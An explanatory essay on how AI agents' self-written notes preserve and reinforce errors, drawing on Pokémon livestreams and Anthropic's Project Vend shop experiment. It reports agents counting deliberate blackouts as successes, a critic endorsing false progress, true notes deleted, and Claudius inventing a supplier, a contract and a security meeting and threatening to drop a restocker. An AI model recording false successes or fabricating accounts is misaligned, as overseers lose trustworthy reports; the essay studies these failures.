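# How AI agents' mistaken notes reinforce themselves

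## What an agent's notes do and how a mistake in them can feed itself

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or pressing a button in a game, sees the result and decides what to do next. Agents that work for hours or weeks keep notes, meaning any text they write for their own later use. Notes let an agent resume a task, but they also preserve its mistakes. While playing Pokémon Red, Anthropic's model Claude noted the wrong location for a building near Mt. Moon and kept returning to a route it had already walked, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the company's research.

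A false note states something untrue or gives a lesson that does not hold where the agent applies it. Some false notes are self-reinforcing errors, meaning that they lead the agent to act in ways that make it more likely to keep them, trust them or write them again.

### Why a long-running agent keeps notes

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training. These stay fixed while the agent works, so nothing that happens in one session changes the model that starts the next. The model's only other source of information is the text in its context window, which has limited space. According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and the model's performance declines well before the window is full.

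An agent starts each new session without any memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's engineers call this the core challenge of long-running agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Osmani repeats the company's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what came before.

Agents do much worse without notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. Agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while those with only a long context window completed roughly 45%.

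The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its view of the task and its memory. It determines when old text leaves the context window and which notes come back into it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, and that the company's engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness. After a reset, an agent has little besides its notes and working files to show what it was doing.

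Notes take several forms. The plainest is a rolling summary: when the conversation nears the limit, the model condenses the older part and carries on from the condensed version, a process that Anthropic calls compaction. A goal list records what the agent has finished and what remains. A memory file holds free text on whatever seemed worth keeping. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for one such system, describes a folder in which Claude can create, edit, rename and delete files, and advises developers to have the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features. (Anthropic's definition of agent memory leaves out compaction, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). For tracing mistakes this hardly matters, since a wrong sentence in a summary reaches the next context window just as surely as one in a file.)

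When an agent has written too much to read in full, it relies on retrieval, which selects a few items from its store (the whole collection of its notes or past records) to put in the context window. A common method turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the items closest to the current task. Some items are trajectories, which are raw records of one task with its actions, observations and outcome. Others are lessons, which are rules or strategies the agent has inferred from trajectories. A trajectory records actions that did take place, even if they were foolish, while a lesson is already an interpretation.

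Du distinguishes three ways to decide what goes into an agent's memory. Developers can write fixed rules, such as summarising every so many turns or dropping records after so many days. They can give the model memory functions and let it choose when to call them. Or they can use reinforcement learning to train the model to store, update and discard records. Anthropic's memory tool leaves the choice to Claude, with a standing instruction to look at the memory folder before doing anything else, record progress, and assume that the context window might reset at any moment. This is a sensible way to avoid losing work, but it also means that the agent reads its old conclusions before it has looked at anything new.

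### The loop in six steps

Du describes agent memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a larger survey, similarly divides it into formation, evolution and retrieval. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the surveys agree that retrieval is fairly well understood, while resolving conflicts, forgetting selectively and updating knowledge, which are all part of management, remain the least solved problems. Following a single mistake requires splitting management into rewriting, reviewing and deleting a note. It also requires a separate step for the action that a note leads to, because the agent's next note will be about the result. The six steps are therefore write, rewrite, read, act, review and delete.

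In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that an API (an interface through which one program calls another) always returns errors with a certain parameter. When the agent *writes* this down, it still has the evidence, but to catch the mistake it would have to ask whether a few failures support the word "always". Du describes a remedy, reflection grounding, which requires the agent to cite specific episodes for each conclusion, but concedes that those episodes may be unrepresentative. An agent can also write a note that is broader than what the user said. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's remark that the agent may go ahead without checking becomes a standing rule against asking for confirmation. Finally, the agent has to choose what to record without knowing what it will need, which is the problem that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from.

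Agents usually condense, merge and update their notes over time. In a *rewrite*, the model often has only the old notes and recent events, not the episodes behind the old notes. It would need that original evidence to detect that a claim was wrong from the start. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example of a rewritten memory that keeps a valid fact along with an incorrect claim from the previous version.

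When the agent *reads* a note, it could still catch an error by treating the note as a claim and comparing it with what it now sees. Provenance, a record of where the note came from and what evidence it rests on, helps with this. Merely moving the note to a less authoritative place seems to do little. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) moved conflicting memory text from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to the bottom of each observation, and the damage stayed the same across 231 long tasks. Reading can also produce an error from a sound note. *The Memory Trap* includes cases in which the memory keeps its original scope but the agent infers a broader rule from it.

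Next the agent *acts*. An action can expose a false note only if its result depends on whether the note is true, and an agent that avoids the API call gets no such result. An experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), on game-playing agents that keep memory files, shows how much one wrong entry can affect behaviour. One agent's file contained the false claim that the Place action could not stack blocks reliably and that the agent should use Throw instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this claim, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose significantly.

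In a *review*, the agent or a critic (a second model call that comments on the agent's work) looks back over what happened. The review can catch a false note if it compares the note with something that does not derive from it, such as a raw log, a test or a person's knowledge. Without such a check, the agent relies on a self-grade, its own judgement of whether the work succeeded, which the false note may also bias. Anthropic offers a scheduled review called dreaming. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming goes through past sessions and the memory store, and that developers can let it change the memory automatically or have people approve the changes first. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that it reads up to 100 past sessions and builds a new memory while leaving the old one intact.

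Properly deleting a false note requires finding it, removing what the agent built on it, and replacing it with the truth. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents with a correct memory record, a corrupted one, or none, on 150 cases in which everything else stays the same. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information the task required. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, add that deleting a rule does not revise the trajectories the agent produced while following it.

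In principle, that gives six chances to catch one mistake, but the chances depend on one another. The note an agent reads influences its actions, the log records those actions, and a reviewer later reads the log.

### Errors that persist and errors that reinforce themselves

Suppose an assistant records a user's birthday as 12 May instead of 21 May. It may carry the wrong date forward for years, through any number of rewrites, but using the date does nothing to reinforce the error. The first early greeting will probably prompt the user to correct it.

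The API note behaves differently. Du points out that an agent with this belief will avoid the call forever and so never collect the evidence that would overturn it. Wang and colleagues describe another way a mistake can reinforce itself. A faulty rule guides the agent through a task, the agent stores the trajectory, and it later infers a new rule from trajectories that contain the faulty actions. The error can return this way even if the agent never sees the old rule while writing the new one. They call this error reproduction and distinguish it from propagation, in which an existing error affects behaviour through retrieval and reuse. Their evidence for error reproduction is an association between earlier and later rules, which fits the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

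An agent's note about a failure can be accurate, but it becomes misleading if it blames the wrong cause. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. A note that the payment failed is accurate and useful. But if the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and retry, the note still recommends the forbidden payment.

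A stale note was true when the agent wrote it, but the world has since changed. For example, a friend has moved house, or a company has changed its API. No check at the time of writing could have caught the problem, so the remedies are to date notes and recheck them later. A stale note can still reinforce itself. If an agent correctly notes that an API is broken and avoids it from then on, it won't find out when the API is fixed.

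Planted text comes from an attacker who gets false statements or instructions into the store. A defender can look for the point of entry or for content that doesn't belong there. The agent's own mistakes leave no such trace, because they enter by the normal route and in the agent's usual wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that an agent that reads its own notes creates a feedback loop, and that its store can drift without any outside source of error. A working system has to handle every kind of error at once. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) lists copied, stale, adversarial and out-of-scope observations among the sources of false memories, and proposes a policy that accepts each candidate memory, rejects it or sends it for review.

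The most detailed classification of such failures comes from Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, who sort agents' errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. A memorization hallucination, in their definition, occurs when an agent takes its memory to be accurate without validating it, and so relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated entries. They divide these into retrieval hallucinations, in which the agent brings up irrelevant or non-existent information, and update hallucinations, in which it modifies or deletes entries wrongly. They name four causes:

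- an initial memory with biased or missing content
- poor retrieval, through bad ranking, bad indexing or a misread query
- poor priorities when the agent forgets entries or merges conflicting ones
- inaccurate writing, such as a summary that omits a crucial detail

Three of these four causes fit the six steps fairly well. Inaccurate writing happens in the write and rewrite steps, poor retrieval in the read step, and poor priorities in the rewrite and delete steps. The remaining cause, the initial memory, comes before the loop. None of the four covers an agent that acts on a wrong entry and then records the result, which is where an error begins to feed itself.

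### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how much the feedback matters. The numbers here are illustrative and come from no measurement.

Suppose that each session adds a false note with probability *p*, and that each false note in the store has a probability *r* of being repaired per session. If the store holds *N* false notes, the expected change over one session is *p* − *rN*. The expected number settles at *N* = *p*/*r*, where additions and repairs balance. With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.01, one session in twenty adds a false note, each false note lasts 100 sessions on average, and the expected number settles at 5.

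Now let each false note also raise the chance of a new one by *a*. The expected change becomes *p* + *aN* − *rN*, and the number settles at *p*/(*r* − *a*), as long as *a* is smaller than *r*. Once *a* reaches *r*, repairs never catch up and the number grows without limit. Starting from an empty store:

| *a* | Settles at | After 100 sessions | After 500 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
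| 0.005 | 10 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | no limit | 5.0 | 25 |
| 0.02 | no limit | 8.5 | about 720 |

After 100 sessions, the store would hold between three and nine false notes in every case, so someone inspecting it could hardly tell whether the number would level off. The largest figure assumes that a single session can write many false notes, which makes *p* + *aN* an expected number rather than a probability. If a session could write at most one, growth would stop at 1/*r*, or 100 notes.

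Holding *r* fixed understates the harm, because a note that steers the agent away from contrary evidence lowers its own chance of repair. Even with *a* at zero, a fall in *r* from 0.01 to 0.002 raises the settled number from 5 to 25.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, prove a related result for a memory with a fixed number of slots, whose contents the agent updates or replaces. In their case, an error is a memory credited with successes it did not cause. If a clean slot becomes erroneous with probability at most γ, and an erroneous slot becomes clean with probability at least λ, the long-run share of erroneous slots is at most γ/(γ + λ). The fixed size also limits the number of errors, since four slots can hold at most four. Chen and colleagues instead study an append-only store, from which the agent never removes anything, so *r* is zero and new true notes can only dilute the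 false ones.

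## False notes in long Pokémon playthroughs

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures, wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders, and finally defeats a group of expert trainers. An average person needs about 26 hours, according to Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). Language models have taken weeks or months. Their playthroughs are livestreamed, showing the screen, the model's reasoning and often its notes. Few other agents have worked in public for so long, so the playthroughs give an unusually full record of how a false note begins and what the agent does because of it.

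### The Claude and Gemini harnesses

David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in mid-2024, and the public stream started in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On each turn, Claude received a screenshot of Pokémon Red with an overlay marking where it could walk. The harness added some values from the game's memory, such as Claude's location and its team's health. Claude could press buttons or send screen coordinates to a navigation tool.

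For long-term memory, Claude had text files that it could write, edit, delete, load and unload. It tended to keep files on its strategy, progress, goals and the area it was exploring. When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary written by Claude. A critic then read the files and pointed out inconsistencies, stale entries and gaps. Claude's instructions included a reminder to rely on these files and not on what it knew about Pokémon from training.

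Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, on 28 March 2025. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and others for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. A summary replaced the record of its actions every 100 turns, and the harness compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. A critic, Guidance Gemini, read the same context as the player every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes. Zhang's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), adds that this critic also suggested what to do next. The suggestions came from the model's training data, not from a published guide, and Zhang warns that they could often be wrong.

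Over 1,000 turns, then, a mistaken goal would go through ten summaries, one further compression and 40 critiques, any of which could remove the mistake or make another copy of it.

The harness also drew a map for Gemini without the model's help. For each tile Gemini explored, the software stored the tile's type (such as water, ground or grass) from the game's memory and counted the visits. Gemini could misread this map, but it couldn't add a wall that wasn't there. Claude had no such record and relied on its own files to know which passages it had tried. In June 2025 Zhang still listed free-form notes as a possible future feature for Gemini, so Gemini's own lasting text consisted mainly of goals and summaries.

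### Claude and the Mt. Moon blackouts

Mt. Moon is a small cave between the first gym and Cerulean City, where the second gym is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been wandering through it for a while, often retracing its steps, when all its Pokémon fainted. Players call this blacking out. The player then continues from the last Pokémon Center they visited, a building where the team can heal.

Claude woke up at a Pokémon Center on the near side of Mt. Moon and decided, with no evidence from the game, that it was on the far side. It added clearing Mt. Moon to its list of achieved goals, and from then on, whenever it found itself in the cave, it assumed it had gone back in by mistake. The critic, working from Claude's notes, firmly agreed that Claude had beaten Mt. Moon and could go straight to Cerulean City.

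This left Claude trying to get out of a cave that it thought it had finished. It wrote a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", a plan to lose a battle on purpose so that the game would move it out of the cave, and it relied on this file and neglected all its others. It would lose, wake up at the Center, search outside for a clear path to Cerulean City that doesn't exist, wander back into the cave and lose again. Claude had done this at least eight times in a row when one viewer wrote about it. Each blackout took Claude to the Center as planned, so Claude counted every one as a success.

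Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, based on an interview with Hershey in spring 2025, reports that after waking up at the Center, Claude deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon because it believed it had made it through. The harness allowed this, and deleting notes on a finished area is sensible. But here one false entry led Claude to delete whatever true entries it had on the cave, including any record of dead ends, just before it needed them again.

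The accounts differ on why Claude blacked out and in which run. Engadget presents the blackouts as a novel way to escape the cave, while the viewer attributes them to Claude's false belief that it had already cleared the cave. These explanations are compatible, since Claude wanted to escape because it thought it was in the wrong place. The viewer places the blackouts in the second streamed run, and Engadget places them in the third. The viewer also says Mt. Moon took a little over three days in the first run and a little under three in the second. Bradshaw reports 78 hours, or three and a quarter days, for run 2, and describes run 3 as still stuck there after 24 hours. The viewer's first run is therefore probably Bradshaw's run 2, and the accounts probably describe the same blackouts.

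Claude got through Mt. Moon slightly faster in the run with the blackout strategy than in the run before it. The developers had expanded the harness between the two runs because the earlier one had ended in a different loop, and better navigation and memory may have saved about as much time as the blackouts wasted. Claude clearly acted on a false note through at least eight losses, but the record doesn't show how quickly it would have left the cave without the note.

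Later, in one of its more promising runs, Claude got stuck because it did not realise that it had to talk to a character named Bill to continue. According to Engadget, it never got out of the resulting loop. Hershey still saw progress, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a guess and act on it for hours, while earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever".

### Gemini and the TEA

Gemini's best-known mistake came from its training data. Partway through Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes FireRed and LeafGreen, the player instead has to bring him a special item, the TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Google reports that Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

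Google says that such fixations were fairly common, and attributes them partly to the goal list and partly to Guidance Gemini. It calls the worst form "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to undo. Gemini would then repeat the false statement and pursue impossible goals. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard blocking an entrance to move. Gemini also came up with a blackout strategy, letting its whole team faint instead of trying to walk out of an area.

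An error is harder to remove when it has been copied to several places. If Gemini dropped a false goal but a summary still mentioned it, the model could restore the goal the next time it read the summary. Claude's belief about Mt. Moon came from misreading a single event, so correcting all the files might have ended it. Gemini's error about the TEA also came from the story of the remake, which was in the model's weights, so the error could have returned when Gemini met the guard even if every note about the TEA was gone.

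To address this source of error, the revised prompt in Zhang's second run told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard its knowledge of events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Google judges that this at least partly worked, because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. It may also have deprived Gemini of some useful knowledge in a few critical places.

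Gemini finished the first run on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. The second run, which began on 22 May, took 406.5 hours, about half as long, even though it included the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that Gemini had skipped the first time. The new prompt explains at most part of the improvement, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a fixed harness, which Zhang had still been building during the first run. Some of the gains were in puzzles that have little to do with false memories of other games. In the Safari Zone, where the player has a limited number of steps to find two required items, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second.

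Both harnesses came to include an instruction to distrust knowledge from training, and the two cases suggest that it can help or hurt. It protects an agent from the TEA error, where the model's memory of the game is wrong. At Mt. Moon it may have hurt. Claude had read many descriptions of Pokémon Red in training, and anyone who knows the map knows that the Center before Mt. Moon isn't in Cerulean City. An instruction to trust the files over this knowledge makes an agent more likely to believe a false file.

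### From Claude Opus 4.5 to victory with Opus 4.7

For most of 2025, new Claude models reached the same parts of Pokémon Red faster but got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was the first to get further. Earlier models wrote many notes but seldom seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 consulted its notes regularly, and once it had written down how to reach a place, it could usually get there again. It passed through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, where a step is one round of reasoning and action.

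Opus 4.5 then spent weeks in Silph Co., an office building with many floors. To get through, the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It also often missed them or mistook them for people. It kept rechecking the floors for just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the game up to that point. Then it picked up the key for no apparent reason.

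The mansion on Cinnabar Island took even longer, at 112,000 steps over several months. Switches in the mansion open some barriers and close others, and Opus 4.5 could not work out which did what. It kept making mistakes and writing them into its notes. The run had reached about 230,000 steps when it was stuck in Victory Road, the final dungeon, so the mansion accounted for roughly half of the total. There, the player has to push boulders onto switches, and Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches.

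Opus 4.5's notes also helped it recover from a serious oversight. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, it left behind an item it would need to move any boulders. When it realised this much later, it used its stored directions to return quickly.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than its predecessor, but got stuck on the same boulders for months. Viewers noticed that it sometimes saw that the switch tile looked different but dismissed it as an item or a floor decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with the puzzles that followed, but it later deleted the note during an overzealous cleanup. Although this case didn't involve a false note, it shows the danger of relying on deletion as a remedy, because an agent that can't tell which of its notes are wrong may also be unable to tell which are valuable.

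Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives a more favourable view of the same model's note-keeping. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a file of lessons from its own failures. In one of those lessons, Claude recorded that a particular wall was solid along its whole length, and included the range of coordinates and the step at which it confirmed this. This note is easier to recheck than a bare statement that the way is blocked. But it is still only reliable if Claude tested the wall properly, which a reader can't tell from the word "confirmed".

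Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. It could see the switches in Victory Road that had stopped both of its predecessors, and it was quicker to try something else when it was stuck. Hershey had also given it two new tools. One zoomed in on part of the screen, though Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. The other saved screenshots for later reference. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it mistook the building for a shop. When it later saw the real shop, it looked at its saved screenshot and worked out that the earlier building was probably the Center. If it had saved only the words "shop with a blue roof", it would have had nothing to correct the mistake with.

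Saved evidence didn't always help. In one boulder puzzle, Opus 4.7's notes and screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but nearly a day passed before the model kept pushing the boulder that way. It also had some luck, because it had thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move that lets the player leave a cave at once. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig when they got confused, which reset their puzzles and lost them progress.

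### Later runs with Gemini 3, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The Gemini project has moved on to Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports a race Zhang held between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four. By spring 2026, Gemini had also beaten Pokémon Blue with a much simpler harness that lacked the map and the specialised puzzle-solving agents.

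Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using only screenshots, but gave no step count and did not publish the harness. Hu built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). On each turn, the model got one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns. In an earlier test of the harness, a small model had written "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. Hu then added a rule to the prompt to treat notes as past guesses and any claim of being stuck as a hypothesis to retest.

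Fable 5's notes also contained things that it hadn't yet seen. It wrote that it would have to fetch a parcel for Professor Oak 141 turns before it first received the parcel in the game. Its prompt included an instruction not to rely on memorised knowledge, as did Zhang's second prompt for Gemini. This was the same kind of mistake as the TEA one, except that the story Fable 5 remembered was correct for FireRed. A reader couldn't tell from the wording of the notes which entries Fable 5 had observed and which it had recalled.

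Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) showed the value of that knowledge more clearly by giving the same model an unfamiliar fan-made game. In 2,000 turns Fable 5 covered about a third as much ground as it had in FireRed. It updated its notes about as often (66 times, against 68), but reported being blocked 905 times, against 264. At turn 456 it walked past a building it had recognised as a Pokémon Center. A later quest required it to go there, and by turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the building was. Hu blames this mainly on the difficulty of turning pictures into a map, though the fan-made game also has harder mazes. The notes failed by omitting the building's location, which a rule that notes are only guesses can't supply.

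Some false notes do little damage. In Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), the model called the game Pokémon Ruby in its notes throughout. Ruby and Sapphire share most of their story, and Fable 5 wrote down both possible names for the villains, so hardly any decision depended on the error. The model never checked which game it was playing, and it won its first badge at about turn 1,110.

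Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* (2026) describes the clearest case of one rewrite leading to a long detour. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, delivered the professor's parcel and correctly recorded the delivery in its notes. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote the notes, leaving out the delivery and copying the old goal back in. Once the harness had compressed away the history of the delivery, the notes were the only record left. Kimi K3 walked back to repeat the finished quest and lost about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of its 2,000-turn limit.

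Hu then changed the prompt. The old version listed what to record and encouraged frequent updates, while the new one let the model decide what to record and warned it that anything missing from a new version would be forgotten. In the next run, Kimi K3 rewrote its notes 69 times instead of 160, made each version about three times as long, and kept track of finished quests. It also wrote that roadside trees were steps it could climb, and labelled this false claim "hard-won, don't re-explore blindly". After that, nothing on the screen led it to correct the note. The new rule may have helped the model keep what it had written, including its mistakes.

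### How much of the delay came from false notes

Judging from the records, these delays had several causes, not only bad notes. The table lists what the accounts support for each episode.

| Episode | Length | Main obstacle | Role of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mt. Moon | just under 3 days | navigation, then a false belief about its location | central to the repeated blackouts |
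| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TEA | many hours | knowledge of the wrong game | goals and summaries could preserve the error |
| Opus 4.5, Silph Co. | about 50,000 steps | missed or ignored items | some part, through poor tracking of floors |
| Opus 4.5, Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 steps | failure to link switches to barriers | wrong entries made it worse |
| Opus 4.6, Victory Road | months | failure to recognise switches | loss of a true note |
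| Small model in Hu's harness | over 1,800 turns | false belief that it couldn't move | central |
| Kimi K3, parcel | about 470 turns | a finished quest back on the goal list | central |

A single false note best explains each of the Mt. Moon blackouts, the small model's paralysis and Kimi K3's detour, because the agent's odd behaviour follows directly from the note and makes little sense without it. Poor vision was probably the larger cause of the delays in Silph Co. and Victory Road, because better notes would not have helped much while the model overlooked what it needed. Opus 4.5 also spent about 8,000 steps circling a gym because it didn't notice a visible tree that it could cut down. When it came back after more than 13,000 steps of other tasks, it found the tree almost at once.

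The mansion is harder to classify because Opus 4.5's false notes came from misunderstanding the switches, but then shaped its next attempts. Nobody has measured how many of the 112,000 steps were due to the misunderstanding and how many to the notes. Viewers also noticed that Opus 4.5 hallucinated most when it thought it was close to its goal. While looking for an elevator in another dungeon, it mistook a plain grey wall for the elevator, even though it had seen the real one earlier. A false note about where something is can therefore lead a model to see it there and write a second note that appears to confirm the first.

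Planning also caused delays. Opus 4.7 had trouble finding its way through a dark tunnel and left to fetch a move that lights it up, although the harness already marked where the model could walk. Readiness to abandon a failing plan protects an agent from a false note, but here it slowed the model down.

### A better model or a better harness

Viewers of these runs have argued since 2025 about whether progress comes from the model or from the software around it, called the harness. The Mt. Moon episode is a good example for those who credit the model. The developers had expanded Claude's harness after an earlier run got stuck, and the new run's notes and critic then helped entrench a new mistake. In these viewers' view, extra components catch some errors and preserve others, and only a stronger model will reliably notice that a plan makes no sense.

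Others replied that a small amount of checking would have been enough, such as giving the same model the plan without the accumulated notes and asking whether it sounds reasonable. Claude might then have recognized at once, from its general knowledge of Pokémon, that the blackout strategy was a mistake. This seems plausible for Mt. Moon, but it would not have worked for the TEA, because the model's general knowledge caused that error.

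Gemini's earlier finish is the best evidence that the harness matters. It completed Pokémon Blue a year before any Claude model completed Pokémon Red. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) compared the two while both were still playing, when Gemini had got further in about 68,000 actions than Claude had in about 215,000. Both models read the screen poorly, but Gemini had detailed text labels and a text version of its map to make up for this. Google reports that when Zhang removed the images, Gemini played about equally well for a while. Zhang asked readers not to treat the streams as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

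Comparisons within one harness show that the model matters too. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, in the same harness as Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a large difference in their progress. Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths. The race between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro is further evidence that the model matters.

Claude's progress is harder to judge because Hershey kept changing the harness. By Opus 4.7, he had removed the critic, the visual hints and some of the general advice, which should have made the game harder. He had also let Claude press more buttons per step, which lowers the step count even if the model plays no better. Nobody has run the older Claude models through the newest harness. Still, Opus 4.7 won without the critic that had endorsed the Mt. Moon error, so a model of that strength can manage its notes well enough to finish the game without a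 critic.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the harness determines which false notes are possible, while the model seems to affect how long they last. Gemini's automatic map prevented false entries about explored tiles, whichever model was playing, but the model could still write false goals. Stronger models seem to abandon bad notes sooner, judging by Hershey's remarks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by what viewers saw in the Opus models. A developer who wants fewer false notes should have the software record whatever it can read directly, but should not expect this to help with beliefs about what to do next.

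### What a single run can establish

Although they come from a single playthrough, the Mt. Moon blackouts show that, without any attacker, an agent can record a false success, have a critic approve it, and build a harmful plan on it. The stream showed Claude's reasoning, so viewers could see it cite the false belief as its reason for losing. This is better evidence that the belief caused the losses than timing alone would be.

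A single run can't show how often this happens. Viewers write about an agent that faints on purpose eight times, but rarely about one that reads a correct note and walks to the right door. Their accounts therefore make false notes look more common than they are, and give little evidence of how many false notes an agent corrects within minutes.

Comparing two runs also cannot measure the effect of a single change if other things differ between them. Hu makes this point about the two Kimi K3 runs, which differed in their starting Pokémon and random encounters as well as in the prompt. The problem is greater for Gemini's 813-hour and 406.5-hour runs, because the model, the harness and the prompt all changed.

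A better test would be fairly simple to set up, because an emulator, the software that runs the game, can save it at any moment. A researcher could save the game just after the first blackout and restart from there many times, half of them with the false entry in Claude's files and half without. The difference in how long Claude took to leave the cave would be the delay the note caused. The experiment that erased a false claim about stacking blocks from another game-playing agent's memory came close to this design, but the accounts of the Pokémon streams describe no similar test.

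## False records in shops, offices and software projects

Agents at work often make false statements, but most accounts don't show where a statement came from or whether the agent relied on it later. A case matches Claude's failure at Mt. Moon only if the agent's own record contains a false entry and the agent later acts on it. Few published cases outside games meet both conditions. Several others come close, and some of them show that a mistaken belief can last a long time without a stored note.

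### The shopkeeper's meeting with security

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked it and played the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also had tools for keeping notes, such as the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

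On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

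Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

This case meets both conditions, since the false entry was in the notes and Claudius then repeated it to staff as the truth. But while Claude's false belief in Pokémon that it had cleared Mt. Moon kept it in a loop, Claudius returned to normal just after recording the invented meeting. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered, so the note may have helped or may only have been a cover story for a change already under way. Nothing in the account suggests that Claudius relied on the entry again or wrote others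 like it, so the case does not demonstrate a self-reinforcing error.

Other mistakes in the shop are harder to link to Claudius's notes. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also agreed to stop offering discount codes after an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, but it was offering them again within days. It is unclear from the write-up whether the invented account number or the new discount policy was ever in the notes. A false note may have caused the payment mistake, and a missing note the return of the discounts, but either could have happened without notes.

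A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a database of customers, suppliers and orders. Like the automatic map in the Gemini harness, these tools stored facts that the agent would otherwise have had to write down correctly. The developers also made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic.

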